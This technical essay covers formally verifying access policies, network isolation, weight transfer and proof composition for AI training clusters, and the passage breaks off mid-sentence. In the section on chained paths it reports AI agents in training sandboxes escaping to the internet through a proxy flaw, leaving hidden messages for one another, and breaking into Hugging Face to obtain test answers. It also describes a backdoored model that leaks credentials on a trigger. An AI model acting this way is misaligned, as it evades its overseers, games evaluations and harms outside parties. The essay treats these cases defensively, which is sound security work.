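A proof about an access policy is of little use if the authorization engine evaluates the policy differently. AWS's engine makes more than a billion decisions per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al.) describes how AWS spent four years replacing the engine with a verified version.

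The engineers wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that uses SMT solvers to automate much of the proof work. They began with a short specification and proved 52 facts about it, including that a deny always overrides an allow. They then wrote a faster implementation and proved that each of its methods returns the same result as the corresponding function in the specification. The running time of the specification's wildcard matcher can grow exponentially with the length of the text, while the implementation's grows only with the square of the length. The implementation has 2,751 lines, and the specification and proofs have 11,570.

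Customers' policies relied on the old engine's behaviour, so the specification had to reproduce it. Tests on generated requests revealed 13 differences. Throughout 2023 the engineers compared both engines on live requests and found seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests, which is about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests per second. AWS deployed it in early 2024, and it makes decisions three times as fast as the old engine. If the old engine had undesirable behaviour that nobody recognised as a mistake, the new specification would now require it.

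The proof assumes that the Java libraries the engine uses behave as described in another 1,557 lines of Dafny. It also covers only the engine's Dafny code, which a compiler written by the team translates into the Java code that AWS runs. The team found several bugs in this compiler by testing it on random programs, but did not prove it correct.

Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access policies, relies more on testing. According to *Cedar*, the language's developers proved safety and security properties of a model of the engine, then ran millions of random tests to check that the real engine, written in Rust, matched the model. They first wrote the model in Dafny and later used the proof assistant Lean, whose website describes the work. AWS's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) reports that this approach found dozens of bugs in the model and the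 implementation.

Cedar also has a validator that checks policies against a description of the application's data. According to AWS, a theorem guarantees that if a policy passes and the data and request fit the description, evaluating the request will not cause a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. A release gate could use Cedar for its approval rules. The theorem would not show that the rules required approvals for the right checkpoint, but Cedar's design also allows exact logical analysis of what a set of policies permits. AWS offers tools that use this analysis to show how a change to a policy would affect access.

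### Which machines can connect

Network rules need a similar analysis. Suppose the serving machines have addresses of the form 10.0.0.x, the training machines have addresses of the form 10.0.1.x, and the release gate is at 10.0.2.5. A firewall protects the training machines and applies the first rule that matches:

| Order | Source | Port | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0.2.5 | 443 | Allow |
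| 2 | 10.0.x.x | 22 | Allow |
| 3 | 10.0.0.x | any | Deny |
| 4 | any | any | Deny |

An engineer added rule 2 for maintenance, since port 22 is the usual port for SSH, a remote-login service. The rules amount to a formula that allows a packet if

(source = 10.0.2.5 ∧ port = 443) ∨ (source in 10.0.x.x ∧ port = 22).

The company asks whether any packet from a serving machine can pass. A solver finds one with source 10.0.0.7 and port 22. Rule 3 would have blocked it, but rule 2 comes first and allows it.

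The packet also needs a route. Tiros, Amazon's tool for this kind of analysis, can represent the network as a graph whose nodes are machines, subnets, routing tables and gateways. Each connection is open only to certain packets. For example, the connection from a machine to its subnet is open only to packets with that machine's address as their source. The solver searches for a packet and a path on which every connection is open to that packet. If the serving machines had no route to training, the faulty firewall rule would do no harm until somebody added a route.

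Backes, Bayless and colleagues describe Tiros in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*. Tiros answers questions about a customer's network using a specification of how AWS's network components behave and a snapshot of that customer's configuration, without sending any packets.

On 10,000 customer networks from December 2018, the faster of two solvers took a median of 1.4 seconds and at most 2.6. It also handled most of the artificial networks with 100,000 virtual machines. But it took almost an hour on one network of 10,000 machines with a huge number of possible paths, which the other solver analysed in 81 seconds. AWS uses Tiros to produce some of the evidence for its payment-card security audits. Before deploying new network designs, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses Tiros to check them for paths that could leak data. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*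 reports that AWS's VPC Reachability Analyzer uses the same formal model as Tiros.

Microsoft has checked firewall rules in its Azure data centers with a tool called SecGuru since 2013. For example, SecGuru enforces a rule that customers' machines cannot reach the SSH ports of management devices. Bjørner and Jayaraman (2015) report in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* that SecGuru ran more than 40,000 checks a month and raised about one alert a day while Microsoft was building out its data centers. A typical alert involved about 16,000 wrong addresses. SecGuru can also search for packets that two sets of rules treat differently. Microsoft used it to shrink an old set of about 3,000 rules to 1,000 without causing an outage.

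SecGuru's developers later extended it to routing tables, and it checked about 500 gigabytes of them a day. These checks can find errors before they have a visible effect. For instance, every router but one in a group of backups might have the wrong settings, and nobody would notice until the correct one failed. By 2018, Microsoft could check hundreds of thousands of routers in minutes. An article by Microsoft Research lists configuration mistakes, software bugs, faulty hardware and changes made while troubleshooting among the causes of the errors found by the checks. Microsoft Research's *Network verification* reports that RCDC, the current tool for routing tables, makes over 5 billion solver queries a day.

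RCDC can work on this scale because Azure's network has a very regular layout. Each router has a fixed role, and if every router does its job, the network behaves as intended. Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) explain in *Validating datacenters at scale* that the tool can therefore check routers separately, without a snapshot of the whole network. However, Xiang (2023) notes that RCDC's method covers one particular property, that traffic can use all the shortest paths. That property concerns availability, so a company that wants to prove isolation also needs firewall checks like SecGuru's.

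Checking components separately is enough only if passing every check guarantees the required property of the whole system. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) describes an outage in which a software defect extended a repair to all the optical devices carrying traffic out of a data center. A safety check should have confirmed that one of two redundant paths would stay available, but it approved the repair because it examined each device individually.

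### What these proofs assume

The formal model has to match the cloud's real behaviour, but some gaps are publicly documented. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* explains that the tool doesn't support certain firewall rules, including those based on lists of domain names, and that its paths through one type of load balancer leave out the balancer and the machines behind it. A company whose isolation depends on an unsupported rule needs other evidence.

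The inventory also has to be complete. A proof about one checkpoint store does not cover forgotten copies elsewhere, and a network proof leaves out any cable, remote-management port or cloud account that is missing from the snapshot.

Even a complete snapshot soon becomes out of date because of configuration drift, the gradual divergence of a system from its approved configuration as people and programs make changes. Google's paper on its network checker, *Libra*, reports that routing in a large data center changes so constantly that even taking an accurate snapshot is difficult. SecGuru checked firewall rules after every router update and once a day, but checking after a change leaves any mistake live for a short time. To prevent this, the company has to check each change before applying it and ensure that nobody can bypass the check.

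Both kinds of tool also assume that each request comes from the identity it presents. If an attacker steals the training system's credentials, p = training is true for the attacker's requests, and the corrected policy allows them.

Finally, the company needs separate checks for who may change the files and who may change the policy. The acceptable policy Y in the worked example allowed every action except reading, so a rule that let a sandbox overwrite checkpoints would have passed the check. So would a rule that let a sandbox rewrite the store's policy, after which the sandbox could grant itself permission to read.

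### Permitted paths that combine into a forbidden one

Suppose the firewall blocks all traffic from serving to training. Serving machines may log in to the gate over SSH, and the gate may log in to training machines. Every connection follows the rules, but someone on a serving machine can reach training by logging in twice. Tiros can detect such chains with a rule that refers to itself. Machine x can tunnel to machine z if

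x can log in to z directly, or x can tunnel to some y and y can tunnel to z.

The tool starts with the direct connections and keeps adding indirectly connected pairs until it finds no more. Here it would add the pair (serving, training), which a check of direct connections would miss.

A chain can also pass through an ordinary service. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), summarises a 2026 incident at OpenAI. The company's training sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a proxy server. In May, AI agents in the sandboxes exploited a flaw in the proxy to reach the internet. They also used the proxy to leave messages for one another, which were still there when OpenAI began training another model in June. OpenAI cleared the messages in early July, but the agents set up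 a new message board within days. That month, agents also broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to a test.

The network rules allowed sandboxes to contact the proxy and the proxy to contact the internet, which together gave the sandboxes a path to the internet. The messages violated noninterference, because what one sandbox could read on the proxy depended on what another had written there.

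If OpenAI had used a tool to check whether a sandbox could reach the internet through any chain of machines, the result would have been yes even with a perfect proxy. Repeating the check with the proxy removed from the graph is more useful. If the sandbox can no longer reach the internet, every path goes through the proxy. Establishing what the proxy lets through then requires a proof about its software, just as the release gate needs a proof about its approval program. A one-way link can't replace that proof, because the proxy has to receive requests and send packages back.

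### What testers found in rented GPU clusters

Nanos and colleagues also tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026, looking for known software flaws and configuration mistakes. Many of the providers were neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The testers reported their findings to the providers, who either confirmed that they had fixed the problems or let the testers verify the fixes.

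Two of the cases involved InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPU servers. Providers separate customers on it by assigning their machines to partitions. In one cluster, which the firm apparently tested in late 2025, the provider had created a new partition but left the default one active. The testers could see 532 machine names and network endpoints, including some belonging to other customers. In the other cluster, the testers' machines belonged to both a private partition and the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. They could see 80 machines but could not get their own four to communicate properly.

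A formal check for this mistake would be simple. If P(A) is the set of partitions that customer A's machines belong to, the operator could require

P(A) ∩ P(B) = ∅

for any two customers A and B, apart from partitions it shares deliberately. The private partition would pass this check and the default one would fail. But Tiros was built for AWS's virtual networks and SecGuru for Azure's, so a neocloud would have to write its own model of InfiniBand.

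Another provider gave each customer a dashboard meant to show only that customer's machines. The database did not enforce this restriction, so the dashboard's access token could read measurements and logs for every customer, including banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. A proof about the dashboard's display rules would have missed the problem.

In the most serious case, a provider's customers shared the Kubernetes control software, although the supplier's documentation advised against this. The software was more than two years out of date, the network rules did not block traffic between customers by default, and a management service on every machine was reachable from the internet. Using two accounts of their own, the testers showed that one customer could run code in another's environment. Tiros-style analysis could have revealed the open connections if someone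 had modelled this network. It would not have detected the outdated software, because a reachability model does not describe bugs in the programs at either end of a connection.

The inventory can fail too. Some Nvidia network cards contain a small computer that enforces the separation between customers. By default, the card trusts the administrator of the server it is plugged into, but in a rented cluster that administrator is often the customer. Even in limited early testing, testers found at least one server where the customer could reach the card's internal computer. Reinstalling the server's software between customers does not erase changes to the card, so the provider has to reset the card separately.

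These results don't show how common each failure is, because the testers did not choose the providers at random and they describe individual cases rather than counting each type of mistake. Still, the failures were mostly basic. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for AI clouds, calls for separate control systems, a restricted network for remote management and a thorough wipe of hardware between customers. Several of the clusters failed to meet requirements this simple, which an operator could check without a formal proof.

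## Moving weights from training to serving: the SL5 standard and RAND's data-center design

Correct access and network rules can ensure that only the release gate copies checkpoints to the serving network. They don't establish which file the gate copies, who approved it or what software is running on the receiving machine. For that, a company relies mainly on cryptography. Two 2026 proposals would also redesign the data center around the weights. One is the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The other, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* by the US research institute RAND, describes facilities that only run finished models.

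### From a finished checkpoint to a signed release

Before the company can serve its trained model with a trillion weights, the training program exports the weights, often converting them to a more compact number format. The conversion changes the file and can change the model's behaviour. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Cryptography can't show that the exported model is as safe as the original, so the company should run its safety tests on the exported version.

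The next step is to compute a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the 2 terabytes of weights to 256 bits, and changing even one weight will almost certainly produce a different result. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, and the method is secure only as long as nobody can find two that do. The best general search takes about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. Engineers can prove that a program computes SHA-256 correctly, but they have to assume that no much faster way to find a matching pair exists.

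The hash also has to cover everything that determines how the model behaves. A checkpoint has many files, so the company can list each file with its hash and then hash the list. If the list leaves out the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model takes as input, an attacker could replace the tokenizer and change the model's answers without altering the weights.

Each approver then signs the release with a private key, and the gate checks the signatures with the matching public keys. Let f be the list of files, H(f) its hash, d the destination and v a version number. A reasonable rule for the gate is to release f to d only if

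two different approvers have signed (H(f), d, v), and v is higher than in any earlier release.

Including H(f) prevents the mistake described earlier, in which the gate accepted last month's approvals for a new checkpoint. The version number v prevents an attacker from reusing old signatures, which remain valid forever, to make the gate release last year's model with a flaw that the company has since fixed. A protocol checker such as Tamarin could prove that the gate follows this rule whatever messages an attacker sends, assuming that the private keys stay secret and the cryptography is unbreakable.

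Such a proof covers keys and messages, so it still relies on approvers being honest and careful. Even a carefully approved model can be unsafe. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model. When a coding tool ran the model, a trigger made it hand over the project's credentials. If a training company unknowingly produced and signed such a model, every signature would be valid. Behaviour tests can't replace signatures either, because a tampered model may behave normally on every test. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise users to establish where a model came from before studying its behaviour.

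A company can also require two people by splitting the key that decrypts the checkpoint. Thiergart and colleagues list this among the ways to enforce dual authorization. Let k be the key. One custodian receives a random string k₁ of the same length, and the other receives

k₂ = k ⊕ k₁,

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 wherever they match. Combining the shares in the same way gives back k. A person who has only k₁ learns nothing, because each possible key corresponds to exactly one value of k₂, and all of these values are equally likely. Unlike the security of a hash, this result doesn't depend on any computation being difficult. It does depend on k₁ being random and on the custodians not colluding. Some machine also has to combine the shares, and that machine then holds the whole key.

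### Delivering the weights and the key

The gate encrypts the checkpoint before sending it. Someone who steals the encrypted files without the key learns little more than their size, and standard authenticated encryption also lets the receiver detect any alteration. Encryption can't guarantee that the files arrive, and it doesn't protect unencrypted copies left behind in training.

The receiving machine still needs the key, and attestation can establish which software would get it. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for this step. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes an exchange much like the key release for confidential virtual machines. The model's owner sets conditions for the machine, which can include attestation of its GPU, and a key broker checks that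 the machine meets them before releasing the decryption key.

OPAQUE reports running this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite provides weaker evidence because its 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPU, so they test the protocol's logic but not the hardware. As with other attestation, an attacker who had extracted a chip's signing key could forge evidence that the broker would accept. The broker can refuse to release the decryption key again if conditions change, but a machine that has already decrypted the weights keeps them until its own software erases them.

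Who can see the decrypted weights depends on where decryption happens. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two arrangements for accelerators with their own protection. In one, only the accelerator has the key, and the host passes on data it can't read. In the other, a program in a protected environment on the processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so the trusted computing base includes that program. The paper does not cover training, backups or the connections between accelerators.

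Pattern Labs and Anthropic also repeat three conditions that a 2024 RAND report set for protecting the most dangerous models. The protected environment has to resist physical attacks, the key has to be generated and stored inside it, and its code has to be audited and signed in advance. AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines don't meet the first condition, because both companies exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Anthropic describes confidential inference as one part of its broader effort to protect its models.

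Even if every earlier step works, a bug in the serving program could expose the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the problems its design does not address, along with network and storage security outside the protected hardware.

### The SL5 standard

Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels that RAND defined in its 2024 report, describes protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues imagine such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier developers do not reach this level. The draft SL5 standard, version 0.1, is written as additions to the US government's general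 catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that companies must start preparing years in advance.

The standard describes an SL5 Network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold every system that needs direct access to the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research on a model's internal workings all take place in these enclaves, and the standard allows training and inference to share one. The main boundary inside the network separates systems that can read the weights from systems that can't.

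Keeping training and inference in one enclave makes sense for preventing theft, because a separate inference enclave would need a route large enough to carry the whole model. It helps less to prevent an unapproved model from going live, because a checkpoint could pass from training to inference without leaving the enclave. The company would have to decide for itself whether that step needs two people's approval.

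The standard has different rules for what crosses each edge:

| What crosses | Rule |
|---|---|
| External data entering the SL5 Network | Waits in a physically separate staging area for automated screening; people review what the screening flags |
| Code entering a Weight Enclave | Needs testing and a cryptographic signature; nobody may program interactively inside |
| Results leaving a Weight Enclave | Pass through hardware that limits the data rate |
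| Weights moving between enclaves | Travel on encrypted physical media if they exceed the limit |
| Network traffic between facilities | Passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers |

The limit on outbound data is the most unusual of these rules. If a connection carries at most C bits per second, copying a model of S bits through it takes at least

S / C seconds.

This holds even if attackers control every computer in the enclave, as long as they don't control the limiting hardware. At 500 kilobits per second, copying all 1.6 × 10^13 bits of the trillion-weight model would take about a year.

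A limit of 500 kilobits per second allows about 62,500 characters of plain text each second, which may be enough for a company's own researchers but not for a popular chatbot. A service that sends out 5 million characters per second would need a limit of at least 40 megabits per second, and at that rate the model's weights could be sent out in under five days. Thiergart and colleagues say their method assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before the responses cross the boundary. They leave the exact limit open.

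The calculation also assumes that the thief wants an exact copy. A version compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4 would take a quarter of the time and might work almost as well. Small secrets get no protection, because a 256-bit key crosses the boundary in about half a millisecond. A thief who already has an encrypted checkpoint needs only the key to decrypt it.

Attackers could also send information through the timing of packets, which a simple count of bits would miss. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a programmable network device physically separate from the server's main processor. The device sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, using dummy data when the server has nothing to send, so someone watching the network sees the same pattern whatever the server is doing. On the prototype, fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took 2.1 to 4.1% longer,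 and the highest throughput for batch inference fell by 1.4%. The design relies on the hardware and on physical security, and the device must be the server's only network connection. IOValve also can't stop the intended recipient from finding weights hidden in an answer, so a company would still need to limit how much data recipients get.

### What the standard leaves unproved and unresolved

The draft relies on testing, signed code, inspections and checks on samples of accelerators before acceptance, and does not require formal verification. It comes closest to requiring it in its treatment of composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that are harmless separately. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of GPU memory to an output buffer, and another might send that buffer to the host. Each has a legitimate use, but running the first on the weights and then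 the second would leak them.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that firmware could allow operations only in an approved order, or that companies could combine operations into larger programs "verified to not exfiltrate data individually or through composition". They don't specify what kind of verification would be sufficient. Noninterference would be a natural specification for such programs, since it would require that data visible to the host depend on the weights only through permitted outputs. The draft lists the feasibility of both approaches for realistic training and inference as an open problem.

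Screening incoming data is another open problem. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available methods for detecting poisoned training data and similar attacks are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and that it is uncertain whether better ones will be developed. The staging area can ensure that all data is screened, but a poisoned file that passes screening will enter the training set through the approved route.

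It is also unclear whether long-distance connections can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. If they can't, sites training a model together might have to exchange updates on disks carried by courier, perhaps once a day. Better software proofs would not settle this question, or others such as whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, and whether a company's own certification of its buildings provides much assurance.

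The SL5 Network covers internal deployment and contains no publicly accessible systems. A company that sells access to a model has to put the weights on machines that can answer customers' requests, but the draft standard has no design for the connection to those machines, which is the last part of the route in the example cluster.

### What a data diode guarantees

A data diode's physical construction lets data flow in only one direction. In a typical optical diode, the sending side has a light source, the receiving side has a light detector, and a single fibre joins them. The receiving side has nothing that can send light back, so no software on either side can reverse the connection.

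For the example cluster, a diode from the release gate to the serving network would let checkpoints through and stop customers' prompts from leaking back towards training. In noninterference terms, a step by the serving network can't change what the gate receives through that fibre. The company would no longer need a proof about the firewall on this route, but it would have to assume that the diode works, that it faces the right way, and that no other connection exists.

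Because a data diode is one-way, the receiver can't confirm that data arrived or ask for a damaged packet again, so the sender has to transmit extra data to allow for errors. Attestation doesn't work over a diode either, because the key server has to send a challenge and receive a signed reply, so the company would need a second channel for the key. A diode also doesn't examine what passes through it, so it would deliver a backdoored checkpoint as reliably as a good one.

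Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, present a formal argument for a design that relies on one-way delivery. An AI terminal with no return path to any network receives signed data by broadcast or through a diode, and gets its session keys through a separate optical channel. The argument relies on the terminal checking each signed packet on arrival. The terminal needs no outward connection because the model runs on it and the user sits in front of it. This protects the user's prompts, but the model is then on a device outside the developer's data center. Srinivasan and Vasu have filed a provisional patent application on the design.

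A serving system needs an outward channel to send answers to people outside the data center. It could receive prompts through one diode and send answers through another, but together these form a two-way connection. If attackers took over the serving program, they could send it a prompt asking for the first thousand weights and read them in the answer. The diodes would still make the system easier to check because each carries data only one way. The company could focus on blocking malicious input on the prompt path and limiting leaks on the answer path.

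### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's design combines diodes with strict partitioning and formally verified protocols between the partitions. RAND calls these partitions realms, but they are unrelated to Arm's Realms. The design is meant to protect the confidentiality and integrity of weights, algorithms and customers' data at Security Level 5. RAND recommends giving each component only the features it needs and using formal methods for the components that most need to be trustworthy.

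In a simple version of such a system, one partition might receive prompts, a second run the model, and a third send answers. A protocol proof could show that the second partition accepts only correctly formed requests and that each answer goes to the person who asked. It could not show that an answer contains nothing secret, for the same reason that a proof about the release gate cannot show what someone has hidden in a checkpoint.

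RAND's design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software makes formal verification much more practical, since every change to verified code can require repairs to its proof, as seL4's developers found. But it also makes urgent security patches and new model versions harder to install. RAND accepts that these constraints limit the design's general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

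In the slide deck *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) describe similar choices. They started from the losses to prevent rather than a list of threats, and removed every step and feature the data center could do without. This left custom equipment, fixed software with no networking, restricted physical inputs, few people on site, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential.

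RAND's design is for trained models only. Inference can use the same software for a long time, whereas researchers constantly change the code they use for training. The data center can't protect the weights before they arrive. A thief who copied the checkpoint from the training cluster would have no reason to attack the data center, so a developer would still need something like the SL5 standard for training.

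RAND argues that companies can build such facilities today with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the complete data center and its verified protocols are still a proposal. The standard is also a draft. Of the work described so far, IOValve and OPAQUE's key exchange have run on real hardware, but the evidence for them is mainly tests and measurements.

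### Proving which computation produced an output

Once the approved model is running, a customer or auditor may want evidence that a particular answer came from it. Attestation at startup is not enough to show this. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time exchange, after which the GPU handles requests without further checks. An attacker could then exploit a bug in a machine-learning library to replace the weights in memory, or a provider could send requests to a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer chose.

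Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, built a system called EVOLVE to detect such changes. It runs in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that nearly every write to memory outside the stack, and every function call whose target is decided at run time, goes through a small monitor. A request then takes four steps:

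1. The customer selects a model and sends an input.
2. The monitor records which model has permission to run and sets a flag to 1.
3. If any other code tries to write to the output, the monitor sets the flag to 0.
4. The hardware signs a report that covers the input, the output and the flag.

Suppose the customer asks for model 1, but a fault causes model 2 to write the answer. The monitor detects a write from the wrong model, and the customer receives a report with the flag set to 0. The monitor also blocks the rest of the program from writing to the flag.

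The monitor's policy checks use components proved correct in F\*, a programming language designed for proofs. The overall guarantee also depends on the compiler rewriting every relevant instruction, on Intel's hardware and firmware, and on the absence of physical attacks and side channels. On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. Applying the method to a large language model, which is much more complex than either, would probably also require a way to monitor GPU code, since EVOLVE's compiler changes how CPU code writes to memory.

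Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. They let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights, but they are extremely slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a result for logistic regression, a very simple model, in which the proof took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training. At those ratios, proving an hour of training would take at least three weeks.

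Other researchers propose recording what a data center does and checking a sample later. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), devices on every cable between a cluster and the outside world hash the traffic. The operator can't later substitute different data without finding a file with the same hash. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design in which the operator keeps the confidential records and gives the auditor only signed hashes. The auditor can choose records at random and have them examined in a secure facility.

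If the auditor checks each record with probability p, the chance of finding at least one of m false records is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 1%, the auditor has about a 95% chance of detecting a scheme that involves 300 false records, but only a 1% chance of detecting a single false record. Sampling therefore works better against a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model than against one that does so once.

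To check whether a recorded answer came from the approved model, the auditor might run the model again on the same input. But the results can differ slightly, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order. Requiring identical results would mean controlling every source of variation in the software and hardware. If the auditor instead accepts small differences in recorded numerical results, a dishonest operator could hide information in the last digits.

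## Combining the proofs for a whole training cluster

To prove its whole training cluster secure, a company would have to connect proofs that different teams wrote about different products. For each part of the example cluster, the table gives the strongest proof, what it covers and what it assumes. The last column shows who could check the assumptions, and when.

| Component | Strongest proof | What it covers | Main assumptions | Who could check them |
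|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate's kernel | seL4 | Separation of programs on one core, on some Arm and RISC-V chips | Boot and assembly code, hardware, list of capabilities | The company, for each build; the chipmaker, for each chip |
| Release gate's approval program | No proof | Nothing | Correct code, secret keys, honest approvers | The company, at each release |
| Virtual machines rented from AWS | Nitro Isolation Engine | Core operations on virtual machines | Rust compiler, Graviton5 chip, unproved parts of the engine | AWS, for each version; outside reviewers, once AWS gives them access |
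| Virtual machines on the company's own Arm servers | SeKVM, a research system | Each machine's data, against a hostile host | Compiler, machine model, good initial state | The company, at each kernel update |
| Firecracker | Bounded checks with Kani | Rate limiter and part of the device code | One thread, fixed queue layout | Firecracker's developers, at each code change |
| Host Linux under the sandboxes | No proof | Nothing | No exploitable bugs | Linux's developers and the company, continuously |
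| Confidential virtual machines | VeriSMo for AMD, a Coq proof for Arm | A security module (AMD), prototype firmware (Arm) | No physical attacks, hardware that matches its description | The chipmaker, for each chip; guards, continuously |
| IOMMU tables on GPU servers | No proof | Nothing | Correct device list and switch settings | The company, at each start and reassignment |
| GPU firmware, memory and links | No proof, except for parts of SPDM | How a device identifies itself | Correct firmware and hardware | Nvidia, for each firmware release |
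| Checkpoint store | Zelkova, plus AWS's verified authorization engine | Every request under a given policy | Complete inventory, no stolen credentials | The company, before each policy change |
| Network rules | Tiros or SecGuru | Every packet in the modelled network | Accurate, current snapshot | The company, before each change and daily |
| Training and serving programs | No proof | Nothing | No bug that leaks weights or prompts | The company, at each code change |
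| Building and staff | No proof | Nothing | Nobody tampers with a server or colludes | Guards and inspectors, continuously |

The company can check its own policies, network rules and device tables, but not the GPU's closed firmware. The parts also change at different rates. A chip stays the same for years, but an engineer may change a firewall rule several times a day, and each change could invalidate a theorem about the whole cluster.

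### When two proofs combine

Suppose the first component guarantees g₁ if assumption a₁ holds, and the second guarantees g₂ if a₂ holds. The two theorems combine if

g₁ ⇒ a₂.

If the first proof's guarantee, g₁, implies the second proof's assumption, a₂, then the first proof's assumption, a₁, alone implies both guarantees, so nobody has to check a₂ separately. If g₁ implies only part of a₂, the rest of a₂ remains an assumption of the combined theorem.

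Both theorems also have to describe the same system. If one assumes that memory operations are never reordered and the other allows reordering, combining them requires extra proofs like those for SeKVM.

seL4's proofs assume well-behaved devices, so they guarantee nothing about a machine whose GPU misbehaves. The proofs being combined also have to assume matching adversaries. The abstract model of AMD's SEV limits what the hypervisor can do, but VeriSMo's proof doesn't, so a guarantee proven in the SEV model doesn't satisfy an assumption about the hypervisor in VeriSMo's proof.

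### A join that works

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, prove a theorem about a whole computer that runs it. If a user types "echo hello world", the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of several listed errors. The theorem covers the kernel, the command shell and the echo program, on eight cores, even if the power fails partway through.

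The proof of each function assumes that the functions it calls meet their specifications. In a simplified case, suppose that "print" sends a message by calling "send" once for each byte. One theorem would state that "print" outputs the whole message if "send" adds one byte to the output. A separate theorem would prove that "send" adds one byte. A short link file then supplies the second theorem as the assumption that the first requires. The same method joins programs to the kernel, because the proof about echo relies on what the kernel guarantees for each system call.

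The link files make up only 3,288 of the development's approximately 1.6 million lines because every proof uses the same compiled kernel and the same model of the machine. The model combines the RISC-V standards body's formal description of the processor with the researchers' own descriptions of memory, devices and power failures.

Proving the final theorem also checks the intermediate specifications, because Rocq would reject the proof if the proofs of two functions relied on conflicting specifications. A reviewer can therefore skip the 85,030 lines of function specifications and read the 4,627 lines that define the theorem's meaning and the about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. A cluster with a separate proof for each component has no such final check, so somebody would have to read the specifications on both sides of every boundary.

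Differences between proof assistants are becoming less of an obstacle. An AI agent with some supervision translated the whole xv6 development from Rocq to Lean, and the result was about half as long. But translation doesn't help when two proofs rely on different claims about the hardware.

### Joins that fail

One step in combining the xv6 proofs failed at first. Two parts of the kernel write to the serial port, one for program output and one for the kernel's own messages. Each checked that the port's queue had room before adding a byte, and each had a valid proof. But if the queue had only one free slot, both parts could see it and then both add a byte, which would overflow the queue.

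In separation logic, each proof claimed to own the queue, so the combined proof would have needed something like

(queue ↦ q) ∗ (queue ↦ q).

This can never be true, because ∗ requires its two sides to describe separate parts of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed the kernel by making both parts take the same lock before using the queue, and the proofs then combined.

The join between a hypervisor and a GPU fails for a different reason: there is no theorem on the GPU's side. Suppose a hypervisor's proof shows that sandbox A learns nothing about training process B's secrets, provided that devices are confined. For A's GPU, that assumption has two parts:

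1. The GPU can reach only A's pages in the computer's memory.
2. Nothing the GPU writes to those pages depends on B's secrets.

A working IOMMU with a correct table guarantees the first part, even if the GPU's firmware is malicious, but it can't guarantee the second. Suppose B used the GPU earlier and left a weight in the GPU's own memory, and the weight's value is 7 in state s and 9 in state t. The hypervisor gives the GPU to A and updates the IOMMU's table correctly. If the firmware has not erased the weight, A can tell the GPU to copy it to A's page 1. The IOMMU allows the copy because the page belongs to A. A then reads 7 in state s and 9 in state t, so noninterference fails even though the hypervisor and the IOMMU both met their specifications.

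A proof that the firmware always erases the GPU's memory would supply this missing guarantee. Without such a proof, the company could keep separate GPUs for sandboxes and for training, and never move a GPU between the two groups. Data left by B could no longer reach A through a reused GPU, and the company can check the GPU assignments itself.

### How doubt accumulates

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the cluster's isolation depends on six independent assumptions, each 99% likely to hold. The chance that all six hold is

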